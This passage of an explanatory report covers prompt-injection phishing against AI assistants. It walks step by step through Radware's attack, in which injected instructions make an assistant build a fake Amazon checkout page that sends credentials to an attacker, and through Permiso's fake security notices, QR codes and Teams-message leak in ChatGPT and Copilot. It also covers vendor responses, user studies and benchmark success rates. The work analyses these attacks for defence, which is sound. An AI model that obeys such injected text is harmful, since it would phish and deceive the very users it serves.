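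Patches to other products have had mixed results. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the user's computer after an earlier report from Zenity, but Zenity got around the fix twice. Of the companies Zenity notified before its August talk, some released patches and others said the behaviour was intended. CTech lists the products as Claude, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, so the problem affects major developers too.

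Google restricts auto browse to websites and actions relevant to the user's task, which should make it harder for an injection to send Gemini somewhere unrelated. The restriction would be less effective against a fake bank email if the user had asked Gemini to deal with their bank. Google tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does and that monitoring it is the most important way to protect themselves, but the product's main attraction is that people can do something else while it works.

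## Phishing pages and alerts inside the answer in 2026

The fake login pages in the tests on Comet were already online when the agent reached them. By January 2026, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, researchers at the security company Radware, had gotten Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT to write the fake page. In May, another security company, Permiso, showed ChatGPT adding a false account notice to its summary of a web page. In both attacks, the user only had to ask an ordinary question and trust the answer. OpenAI's bug-reporting service rejected both reports, which started a dispute over whether this kind of phishing is a product flaw.

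### A shop page written for one customer

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes an attack that begins with instructions in a shared document or an email. The document can be a genuine finance report that colleagues use every day, so the attacker needs edit access or the account of someone who has it. The email only has to reach a mailbox that the assistant can read. Neither contains program code, so a conventional virus scanner has little to find.

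In Radware's example, the attack then went as follows.

1. The user asked the assistant to find the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon.
2. Following the injected instructions, the assistant wrote a page in HTML, the language of web pages, that resembled Amazon's product and checkout pages.
3. The assistant told the user that the answer was ready and gave a link.
4. The user clicked the link, which downloaded the page as a file, and opened the file.
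5. The page asked for an email address, password, shipping address and card details.
6. When the user submitted the form, the page put the entries into a web address on the researchers' server and requested that address.

The attacker chose the form's fields in advance, and the model designed the rest of the page around the user's request. According to Radware, a question about a bank or clothes could have produced a matching page. Before sending the user's entries, the page converted them to Base64, a way of writing any data in characters that fit in a web address. Anyone who receives the text can convert it back, because Base64 is not encryption.

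In Radware's other variant, the assistant fills the file with personal details it can already see, such as the user's home address and daily routine. The file sends those details out as soon as the user opens it.

Radware doesn't explain how the assistant came to read a finance report when the user's question was about headphones. The user may have uploaded the report earlier in the conversation, leaving its instructions in the context, or the assistant may have searched a connected mailbox. The difference matters to an attacker, who needs the assistant to read the injection before the user asks about something that involves a password or a payment. Radware also doesn't say which of the two assistants wrote the headphones page, or how often either of them followed the injected instructions.

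### A lure that fits the request

In earlier attacks, the lure was either the same for everyone or depended on the attacker guessing the user's question. Bing Chat offered users an Amazon gift card whatever they asked about, and Michael Bargury's attack on Copilot worked only if the victim asked how to reach one Microsoft site. Radware's instructions have the assistant build a page for whatever the user wants, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the question.

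The attacker also doesn't need a phishing site. An ordinary phishing page has a public address before its victims arrive, and security companies search for such pages and add them to the lists browsers use to warn people. These lists can be slow to update, as Guardio's bank test showed. But a page that an assistant has just written for one user, who opens it from their own disk, has no public address to list.

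A vendor's link check would probably find little to flag either, because the link in the reply leads to a file the assistant made, and the attacker's address is inside that file.

The attacker still needs a server to receive the data. Once somebody reported the server's address, browsers and company networks could block it, which would disable every page that relies on the server. But the server doesn't have to display anything suspicious, so investigators may take longer to recognise it than a copy of a bank's website.

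The password never enters the conversation with the assistant, because the user types it into a file on their own computer after the assistant has finished. This limits some of Radware's proposed defences. The company suggests looking for sensitive information in web addresses, which could catch an assistant leaking a mailbox. It would not help an assistant's vendor catch the shop page, because the address containing the password doesn't exist until the user submits the form.

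Radware's proposal to cut generated files off from outside servers would work better, because the form then could not send the entries anywhere. ChatGPT already restricts the HTML it displays in the chat. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) explains that ChatGPT runs such pages in a sandbox, a closed-off frame meant to keep their code away from the user's account. But a file the user downloads and opens separately runs outside that frame.

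The delivery is awkward compared with the lure. Someone who asked for the cheapest headphones gets a file to download instead of a list of prices. When they open it, the address bar shows a location on their own disk instead of amazon.com, and a password manager would not normally offer the Amazon password there. They then have to type a password and a card number to buy something they may only have wanted to compare. Some people would surely do it, but a careful user could stop at any of these steps.

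### A security notice under a genuine summary

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, by the researcher Andi Ahmeti, appeared on 29 May 2026. Ahmeti used Firefox, which lets people send the page they are reading to ChatGPT for a summary. The test page was a GitHub README, the introductory page of a software project, with added instructions for the assistant.

ChatGPT summarised the project correctly. It then showed a notice that someone had added a new device, a Chrome browser on Linux in Pristina, to the user's account, followed by a live link to an address Ahmeti had chosen. The correct summary helps the deception because the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to suspect anything went wrong.

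Here the attacker wrote the lure, whereas in Radware's attack the model did. Ahmeti's text set out the structure of the whole answer, left a gap for the real summary and supplied the notice. The notice is unrelated to the software project, and in this it resembles the account warnings that researchers got from Bing Chat in 2023 and Gemini in 2024. As with Tenable's blog comments, though, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim, and can put the text in a README, a help article or a product page.

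To check whether GitHub was the cause, Ahmeti put similar instructions near the bottom of a page about Kosovo on a separate website. ChatGPT again wrote a normal summary and added the attacker's link, this time presenting it as an additional resource. Permiso says Firefox isn't at fault either, since it only passes the page to ChatGPT.

Permiso mostly blames the renderer, the part of ChatGPT's website that turns Markdown into formatted text. The renderer made the attacker's link clickable and didn't show that it came from the summarised page. But the model must first have followed instructions on the page, because a normal summary of a software project doesn't contain a security notice. Fixing either the renderer or the model could have stopped the attack.

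Labelling the source of every sentence would be hard because a model mixes and rewrites text from its sources. Labelling links would be easier, since the software could compare each address in the answer with those in the source page and mark any matches. A user who saw that a warning about their ChatGPT account contained a link from a stranger's README would have good reason to distrust the warning.

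Permiso doesn't explain how the address got past OpenAI's link check, which is weaker against phishing pages than against data leaks.

### Why a QR code leaves the desktop's protections behind

In another version of the attack, the false notice contained a QR code instead of a text link. The injected text contained an instruction to include the code as an image from the attacker's online storage, and ChatGPT displayed it in its answer, where the user could scan it.

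A QR code bypasses a desktop computer's protections against phishing links because the computer only displays a picture and the phone opens the page. With an ordinary link, the user can hover over it to see the address, the browser can compare that address with a list of dangerous sites, and an employer's security software may rewrite or block the link. If the user still reaches the page on the computer, a password manager won't fill in the password for a domain it doesn't recognise. A vendor that checks the addresses in an answer would see where the QR code picture is stored but would have to decode it to learn where it leads.

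Permiso is right that a QR code avoids the desktop's defences, and the phone that scans it may be the user's own and outside the employer's filters. But phones have some defences too. Most phone cameras show at least part of the address before opening it, phone browsers can warn about known phishing sites, and a password manager on the phone checks the domain. The attacker therefore gains most from users whose phones are less protected than their work computers. Scanning a code also takes more effort than clicking, and it is hardly practical for someone already reading ChatGPT on their phone.

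Users' habits may matter as much as software. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) points out that security training teaches employees to hover over links but doesn't warn them against scanning a QR code in a ChatGPT answer. People also scan codes to link a phone to an account or set up two-step sign-in, so a code beside a new-device alert could look like part of a normal check.

Permiso also used an image as a tracker. When ChatGPT displayed the answer, the attacker's server could log the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time, but not passwords. An attacker can learn from this that a particular person has just read a particular page through ChatGPT, which could help them time a later phishing message.

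Ahmeti's screenshots show the notice and the QR code on the screen. Permiso doesn't report how many times ChatGPT ignored the instructions, and it doesn't describe a login page behind the link or any user who was fooled.

### The same kind of alert in Copilot

Ahmeti had produced a similar alert in Microsoft Copilot a few months earlier. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes emails whose text made Copilot end its summary with a warning about an unrecognised sign-in and a link to secure the account.

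Whether Copilot followed the injected instructions depended on how the email was written and where the user asked for the summary. When the instructions were short and obvious, Copilot refused to summarise the email. With longer and more natural emails, the "Summarize" button in Outlook sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included parts of the injected text. The Copilot side panel in Outlook was usually less susceptible, but it followed the instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Microsoft Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text.

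Users see these as the same assistant, and Permiso expects them to turn to whichever version answers, so someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may try Teams. If that is right, a strict filter in one app protects users much less than its results there suggest.

In one test, the injected text also had Copilot look up the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague and put them in the link's address. Clicking the false security alert would then have leaked the messages, even if the user typed nothing on the page that opened. This leak later made it harder to tell exactly what Microsoft had agreed to fix.

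### How Microsoft and OpenAI answered

The two companies received four reports in about three months. OpenAI's came through Bugcrowd, a service that collects and sorts reports of security problems for other companies.

| Attack | Vendor | First report, 2026 | Vendor's answer | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radware's generated files | Microsoft | 16 January | Passed the findings to the product team | Radware could not repeat the attack |
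| Radware's generated files | OpenAI | 31 January | "Not Applicable" on 4 February | Radware could not repeat the attack |
| Permiso's alert in Copilot | Microsoft | 23 January | Reproduced the behaviour by 28 January | Patch complete on 11 March |
| Permiso's ChatGPhish | OpenAI | 29 April | "Not Reproducible" on 30 April; a revised report became "Not Applicable" and then a duplicate | Permiso reports no fix |

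Some of the trouble with ChatGPhish may have come from the first report, which OpenAI said lacked the details needed to reproduce the problem. The report's title also claimed cross-site scripting, a serious flaw that lets an attacker run code inside someone else's website. Permiso's published account doesn't demonstrate cross-site scripting, and the title of the revised report of 1 May no longer mentions it.

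The revised report included screenshots and fuller instructions. OpenAI in the end classified it as a duplicate, meaning that it considered the issue the same as one it had already received. Permiso doesn't say who had reported it before or whether OpenAI had accepted that report. On 7 May Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact further, and its timeline records no answer before publication three weeks later. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) says the outlet asked OpenAI for comment but includes no reply.

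### Product flaw or ordinary deception?

OpenAI's reason for rejecting Radware's report is known only from Radware's account of Bugcrowd's message. According to that message, the report had not shown how the attack differed from other cases of persuading a victim to process or open a malicious file. Radware replied that the user starts the exchange, is waiting for an answer and receives the link from a system they already trust, and that the assistant can tailor the lure to the user's task. Radware received no further response.

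OpenAI's comparison works well for the last steps of the attack, in which the user downloads an HTML file, opens it and types a password into it. An attacker could send the same file as an email attachment, and no software company can treat every time a user is deceived as a bug in its product.

It fits the beginning of the attack less well. When an attacker persuades someone to open a malicious attachment, the attacker does the persuading and supplies the file. Here the finance report does nothing if the user opens it in a word processor, and in the email version the user doesn't have to open the email. The assistant writes the harmful file and presents it as the answer. OpenAI can change what its assistant writes and which files it offers, but it can't control what strangers attach to their emails.

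Radware's argument about trust is easiest to judge by comparison with an ordinary scam. *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an email with a false bill for 23.80 dollars and a link that passes through Google to a copy of OpenAI's login page. The recipient can look at the sender, ask whether they owe any money and check the address bar. A user who asked an assistant for headphones and got a shop page can also check the address bar, but there is no sender to look at, and the page resembles what they asked for.

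The researchers make a good case that the usual clues are missing, but Radware did not test its page on anyone unaware of the attack, so its work doesn't show whether more people are fooled as a result. Exploiting users' trust is also not enough to make something a product flaw. People who search for their bank and click a fraudulent result also started the exchange and trust the search engine, but most people would call that fraud rather than a bug.

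A better argument for Radware's side is that the author of a document has no authority to decide what the assistant does for its reader. OpenAI's own message format gives instructions in retrieved text the lowest priority. By that standard, the product had already failed when it followed the instructions in the finance report, even if the user wasn't fooled by the shop page and closed it.

OpenAI does reward some reports of this kind. On 25 March 2026, between the two rejections, the company launched a programme for safety problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) says the programme covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it act harmfully or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. SecurityWeek's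 *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the rules cover connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as a mailbox, and that rewards go up to 7,500 dollars.

The email version of Radware's attack looks close to this description. ChatGPhish fits less clearly because an assistant that summarises a page is hardly an agent, though the attack might qualify as a direct path to harm. Neither company has published a success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether either attack would have met the 50 percent requirement.

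Requiring a victim to click something does not seem to disqualify a report. In October 2026 Willison described an attack by Parameter Labs in which a signed-in user opened a shared ChatGPT link, and code behind the link could then read their private data or act in their name. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $5,000. The important difference is probably that, after the click, Parameter Labs' code could take the data by itself, while Radware's shop page needed the user to type it in.

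Microsoft's decision on Permiso's Copilot alert supports the same conclusion. The company gave the problem a CVE number, which identifies it in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10 and notes that the attack requires the user to do something. But Microsoft's title for the entry, reproduced in GCVE (2026), calls the problem "information disclosure", which describes the leak of Teams messages through the link. The entry therefore doesn't show that Microsoft would have registered a false alert that only led to a phishing page. Google had closed HiddenLayer's report of such an alert in Gemini as intended behaviour.

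At least one smaller developer did patch a flaw that allowed deceptive summaries. The Hacker News (2026) mentions WebPromptTrap, an attack on the open-source browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in an article produced a summary that tricked the user into approving an authorisation step. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

Vendors seem readier to accept a report when a product leaks data than when it persuades someone to hand the data over. This is understandable, since engineers can prove that they have closed a leak but can't easily prove that an assistant will never mislead anyone. The classification still matters to users, because a company can learn from a CVE entry which versions are affected and when the vendor dealt with the problem. If a report is marked "Not Applicable", the attack can stop working without anyone outside the vendor knowing why, or whether it could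 work again.

### What still works

In later tests, Radware's researchers could no longer reproduce their attack on Copilot or ChatGPT, and they take this as a sign that the vendors had blocked their particular methods. Radware doesn't say when it ran the new tests or how many attempts it made. Microsoft had at least promised to pass the findings on, but in OpenAI's case the cause could be a deliberate fix or a newer model that happened to resist the same wording. A differently worded injection might still work.

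CloudEagle says that The Register, a technology news site, independently reproduced the ChatGPhish behaviour on the day Permiso published it. CloudEagle gives no details of that test, and neither The Hacker News nor Expert Insights reports one of its own, so the claim remains unconfirmed. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix.

Users can now turn off some of the features the attack relies on. Six days after Permiso published its findings, OpenAI began offering personal account holders Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it had first introduced for large organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as protection for people with higher security needs and doesn't mention ChatGPhish. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages and may not display images in its ordinary answers, which should remove both the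 QR code and the tracking image.

A false notice could still appear in an answer when ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is on. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect an answer. The setting is meant to stop data leaks, and a phishing link can work without one. It also turns off agent mode and deep research, so the people who rely most on ChatGPT to read the web lose the most by using it. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews, since patched, that had let chats leak despite the setting.

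## Experiments on whether people comply

In most of the demonstrations on Bing Chat, Copilot, ChatGPT and Comet, the researchers played the victims themselves, so their tests can't show how often an unsuspecting person would enter a password or open a link. Two larger experiments used people who didn't know about the attack. One measured how much personal information people give a chatbot that is trying to collect it, and the other measured how often people notice an agent working against them.

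### Four ways to ask

For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They told participants only that they wanted to learn about experiences with a chatbot, and revealed the full purpose at the end. They excluded people who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or filled in the survey carelessly, which left 502.

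The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 12 chatbots, with 40 to 45 people per chatbot. Each chatbot combined one of three openly available models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with one of four sets of instructions.

- The benign chatbot simply chatted with the user.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbot first did what the user wanted, and then asked.
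- The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and promised confidentiality.

The models refused when the researchers simply told them to collect personal information, but agreed when the instructions gave them a role in which asking for it seemed normal.

The researchers measured disclosure with NuExtract, a language model trained to extract facts from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, and the researchers counted the items it found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results largely matched the software's. The count gives a hobby the same weight as a home address, and it includes false answers.

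Most people told the benign chatbots almost nothing. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected less than those two but significantly more than the benign ones.

People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They gave sensitive details such as health conditions and income less often, either because they were cautious or because the chatbots seldom asked. The 103 categories included credit card numbers, but the researchers don't describe anyone giving one. Everyday details can still do harm if they identify someone who wants to stay anonymous, like the journalist in the Bing Chat demonstration.

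### More answers, but more false ones

People who talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots felt that the chatbots asked for too much and that the questions were less relevant. They rated the risk to their privacy higher and more often admitted giving false or incomplete answers. They expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots and a fifth of those with user-benefit chatbots. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. Another had asked for advice about changing jobs and was annoyed when the chatbot asked for a name and age instead of skills.

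Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found the sympathetic stories inauthentic. Participants trusted these chatbots about as much as the benign ones and were equally unlikely to report giving false information. These chatbots' questions usually followed from what the person had just said, so they seemed like part of the conversation.

Survey answers about lying may be false, so the researchers compared some participants' statements in the chat with their Prolific profiles. They could check 61 people, and 57 had been honest in the survey about whether they gave false details. Of the 40 people confirmed to have lied to a chatbot, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit one, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one.

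In the abstract, the researchers describe the social strategies, meaning the reciprocal chatbots, as the most effective at extracting personal information. By their own count, these chatbots were the least effective of the three malicious kinds. The claim makes sense only if "effective" also means getting true answers without arousing suspicion, and the researchers later write that these chatbots elicit "less but more truthful data". They never counted the true answers separately, so the direct chatbots may still have collected more true facts in total, mixed with false ones.

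Accuracy should matter more than quantity to an attacker who wants a password, because a password with one wrong letter is useless, while a personal profile with a few errors is still useful. This favours the reciprocal approach, but its questions worked because they fitted the conversation, and very few conversations lead naturally to a password. The pretexts in the attacks on Slack AI and Copilot, an expired session and a site that requires a login, give users a reason to enter a password, which sympathy can't do.

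The largest model, Llama 3 70B, got significantly more information than the other two, although people noticed that it asked too much, often several questions at once. Mistral usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then drifted into just answering the user's questions. An assistant with an injected persona could likewise stop asking after a few exchanges. All three models were old by late 2026, and the result for the largest one suggests that a newer model might collect more.

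### A web form for comparison

To compare the chatbots with an ordinary way of collecting data, Zhan and colleagues gave another 50 people a form before a promised conversation with a chatbot. The form asked for optional personal details and said they would make the conversation more personal. Twelve people (24 percent) gave any. Disclosure was higher with two of the malicious chatbots, with 97.5 percent of people disclosing something to the user-benefit chatbot and 93 percent to the reciprocal one.

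The gap is large, but the comparison favours the chatbots. The researchers compared the form with only two of their nine malicious chatbots, chosen because they had been the most successful. Both ran on the largest model. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas someone in a conversation has to refuse or ignore a question. A phishing page normally has no such button, so the 24 percent is not an estimate of how many people would enter their data on one.

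A second comparison is weaker because it sets a share of questions against a share of people. The researchers report that people answered 84 and 88 percent of the two chatbots' personal questions, while 6 percent of people completed the whole form. The difference in how much detail people gave is more convincing. The longest voluntary remark on the form was a short sentence about family and reading, while one person who asked a chatbot for honeymoon advice described how they had met their partner and mentioned that their mother disapproved.

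The experiment shows that many people will tell a chatbot about themselves if it keeps asking, including some who think it asks too much. It doesn't show what they would tell a hijacked assistant. The researchers put their instructions where an operator's would go, so their chatbots resemble the custom GPTs that attackers can build. The chatbots also ran on a university's website, and participants who trusted the researchers may have trusted the chatbots for that reason. Such trust doesn't make the answers unrealistic. In *Power of Words* (2025), a later study of covert questioning, participants used a site that imitated ChatGPT and confirmed afterwards that they had given genuine information.

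### Agents that worked against their users

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to hijacking. They built a website where people worked with GPT-4o agents, and planted attacks in the material and tools the agents used. After excluding 26 people for poor-quality work, they had 303 participants, who were mostly well educated and used AI often. About 39 percent worked in IT or another technical job.

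Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. In one task, the participant acted as a hiring manager, and hidden text in a candidate's CV made the agent exaggerate the candidate's qualifications. In another, an email made the agent collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. In a third, an instruction in the description of one of its tools made an AI travel agent add 10 dollars to a competitor's fare. The other six tasks involved cover letters, a medical questionnaire, a code review, a web search, a choice of software package and a set of bookings.

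The agent didn't ask for a password or card number in any of the nine tasks. The participants mostly had to notice that something was wrong with the agent's work, and in the email task the damage didn't require them to do anything. A phishing attack has to show the user its request, which might make it easier to notice than hidden text in a CV, but a request that looks routine may not seem unusual.

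The attacks succeeded in 98.9 percent of the researchers' test runs, so nearly every participant should have encountered them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of warning. The basic warning was a single notice at the start of the experiment. The second was a small icon and a reminder with every reply. The third was a dialog box that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and the person had to acknowledge it before continuing.

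The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer also had to describe the problem, so the researchers could judge whether they had identified the attack.

| Kind of warning | Noticed anything | People, according to the text | People, according to the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
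| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 101 | 183 |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 103 | 60 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 99 | 60 |

Only 2.7 percent of participants identified the attack in the basic condition, compared with 17.2 percent when an alert interrupted them. Everyone in the basic condition received a warning notice, so the result doesn't show how people behave without any warning. But only 24 percent of them remembered seeing the notice, so it probably made little difference to most of them.

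### Which group sizes are right

Li and colleagues give different group sizes in the text and the tables, and don't explain the difference. Both sets add up to 303. The sizes in the tables fit the results better because they give the reported overall rate of 14.1 percent, while the sizes in the text would give about 18 percent. The rates for single tasks in the alert condition also include 15, 40 and 50 percent, which is consistent with groups of 20 people.

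If the tables are right, the evidence that the alert helps comes from few people. On the web search task, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8 percent with the notice to 50 percent with the alert, but the latter would be only about ten people. The general pattern is more reliable because it combines all nine tasks.

The researchers describe the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but this can't be right either. They report elsewhere that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, perceived an attack, which is higher than the rate in any of the three conditions. The rates most likely count tasks, with three for each person. In that case, between 9 and 26 percent of the people in the basic condition noticed at least one attack, depending on how many people noticed more than one. Even at the top of that range, about three-quarters noticed no attack in any of their three tasks.

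### Confidence and expertise did not help

Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants felt very or extremely confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output. These participants noticed attacks 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the others, a difference chance could easily explain.

Li and colleagues also report that technical experts did worse than other people, which they call the "expert's paradox". The difference is small in every condition. With only the initial notice, for example, experts noticed 6.8 percent of attacks and others noticed 9.6 percent. Some of the groups had only 20 or 30 people, and the researchers give no significance test for the comparison. The results still suggest that technical knowledge offers little protection.

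People who reported little trust in the agent's work on a task noticed attacks 23 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who trusted it more. The researchers treat low trust as a cause of noticing, but noticing a strange result could just as plausibly lower trust. Trust measured before the experiment gives mixed evidence. The 85 people who perceived an attack started with slightly less trust than the others, but another analysis found that initial trust made no difference.

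### Why warnings often fail

Interrupting people with an alert worked better than showing them a notice, but three-quarters of the answers in the alert condition still reported nothing unusual. Li and colleagues found that alerts helped most when the work was easy to check. For cover letters, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3 percent to 40 percent. For email and travel, where checking meant reading messages or comparing prices, it rose only from a little under 10 percent to 15 percent.

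Alerts in a real product would probably work less well than in the experiment, where the researchers had planted the attacks themselves and so knew when to show an alert. A vendor's software would have to recognise suspicious output first, and it would miss some attacks and interrupt harmless work.

Warnings can also reassure people. Among participants who missed the attacks, those who had seen reminders or alerts often trusted AI more after the experiment, apparently because they took the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them. One said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

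Even a warning that people understand may not change what they do. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a person who asked a chatbot for investment advice and was warned about unverified stock tips. The person called the warning helpful, then told the chatbot how much they wanted to invest and asked for an exact day-by-day trading plan. They also said they would consult a professional before acting, so the warning may have affected how they used the advice.

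Users who see too many requests for approval may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often approval works.

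People had similar trouble with older software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few users read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app. The paper adds that agents create a further difficulty, because the action a user is approving may not contain the information they need. A login request can look the same whether the agent reached the page through the user's bookmark or through a stranger's email. A prompt that explained how the agent got there would give the user some basis for deciding whether to approve the request.

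### Following a compromised chatbot's advice

Li and colleagues mainly measured what people noticed rather than what they did. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recorded people's actions in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, but with only 15 participants. They asked each participant to set up a Windows computer for working from home, with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a model they had trained to give bad advice on the last two.

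The bad advice included choosing a password of three or four letters, running several antivirus programs at once and turning off the screen lock. Eight people followed all the bad advice they received and four followed some of it. Nobody reported suspecting deception, though several doubted individual answers.

One participant doubted the chatbot's firewall instructions but, having no experience with firewalls, followed them anyway. Most people recognised that turning off the screen lock was a bad idea, but many who didn't know better thought the advice to install more antivirus software was sensible.

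People were therefore best at rejecting advice that contradicted something they already knew. Such knowledge would help less against phishing, because a request to sign in again doesn't contradict anything they know.

The experiment probably overstates how often people would obey at home. Participants had instructions to consult the chatbot, no internet access to check its answers, and no real account or money to lose. They were also using a computer that wasn't theirs.

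### Clicks on emails are a different measure

No published experiment appears to have measured how many people click a phishing link, or enter a password or card number, because an assistant suggested it. But there are good figures for phishing emails written by AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 people and found that 12 percent clicked the link in a control email. When AI researched the recipient and wrote a personal message, 54 percent clicked, the same share as for messages by human experts.

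A much larger field experiment supports the same conclusion. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from a Berlin research institute, reports that personalised phishing raised click rates by a factor of 2.4 among 7,700 participants. An assistant can also tailor its lure to the user, so personalisation might help there too. But in both studies people received AI-written emails rather than requests from an assistant they had chosen to use. A person who clicks also still has to enter their password on the page to lose it.

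*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested compliance after 22 people had exchanged messages for seven days with two partners, a human and a language model. When the partners then made a request, 46 percent complied with the model's and 18 percent with the human's. The participants believed both partners were people, so the study shows how well a model can build trust when people don't know it is a model.

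A hijacked assistant doesn't hide that it is an AI, which could make people either more or less willing to comply. Some users interviewed for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) saw the chatbot as an authority that would not mislead them. One took a biased suggestion as objective fact and dismissed the idea that it could be manipulation. Such trust would support Radware's argument that users trust a phishing page more when their own assistant provides it, but a few interviews can't show how common it is.

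## How often current models obey, and what criminals have done

A user can comply with a malicious request only if the model has first obeyed the injected text. Most of the demonstrations from 2023 to 2026 show that a model obeyed at least once, but few report how often. The best source of rates is the system card, a document in which an AI company describes its safety tests of a new model. These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can adapt, and which safeguards are on.

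### One benchmark, fifteen attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents with injected text. It built a benchmark from about 1,800 of the submitted attacks that had worked on several models. The tasks involve writing code, calling tools, and computer use, in which the agent looks at a screen and operates the computer as a person would. The score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

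Anthropic published results for several companies' models in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, gives results on an almost identical set of attacks.

| Model | Reported by | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.1% | 1.0% | None specific to injection |
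| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% | 4.8% | None specific to injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | 8.5% | On |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | Not given | 9.2% | Public version, safeguards unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not given | 27.0% | Not stated |

Anthropic calls Gemini 3.7 Flash the strongest model from another company, so it must have left Astra out or measured it differently. Most of the other rival models Anthropic tested were between 24 and 53 percent. The Gemini figure comes from a competitor because Google has published little. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found no prompt injection results for the Gemini 3 models.

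The test uses a fixed set of attacks, so a model's score can get worse when newer attacks are added, even if the model hasn't changed. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced attack success rates of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. By September the rates were 4.8 and 27.0 percent. Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks to its report, and Sol's rate probably rose for a similar reason.

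Failure rates also differ by type of task. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the tool-use tasks and nearly all of those in coding, but in computer use attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1 percent of the time. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on this benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). People who use a cheap or fast model may therefore have less protection than the headline figures suggest.

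### Attackers that learn from their failures

Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better injections by practising. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the new ones, with 200 attempts at each.

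For the browser test, attackers first wrote injections that succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then tried these injections on its newer models in 110 web environments.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, injection safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios breached, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
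| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also turned on "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

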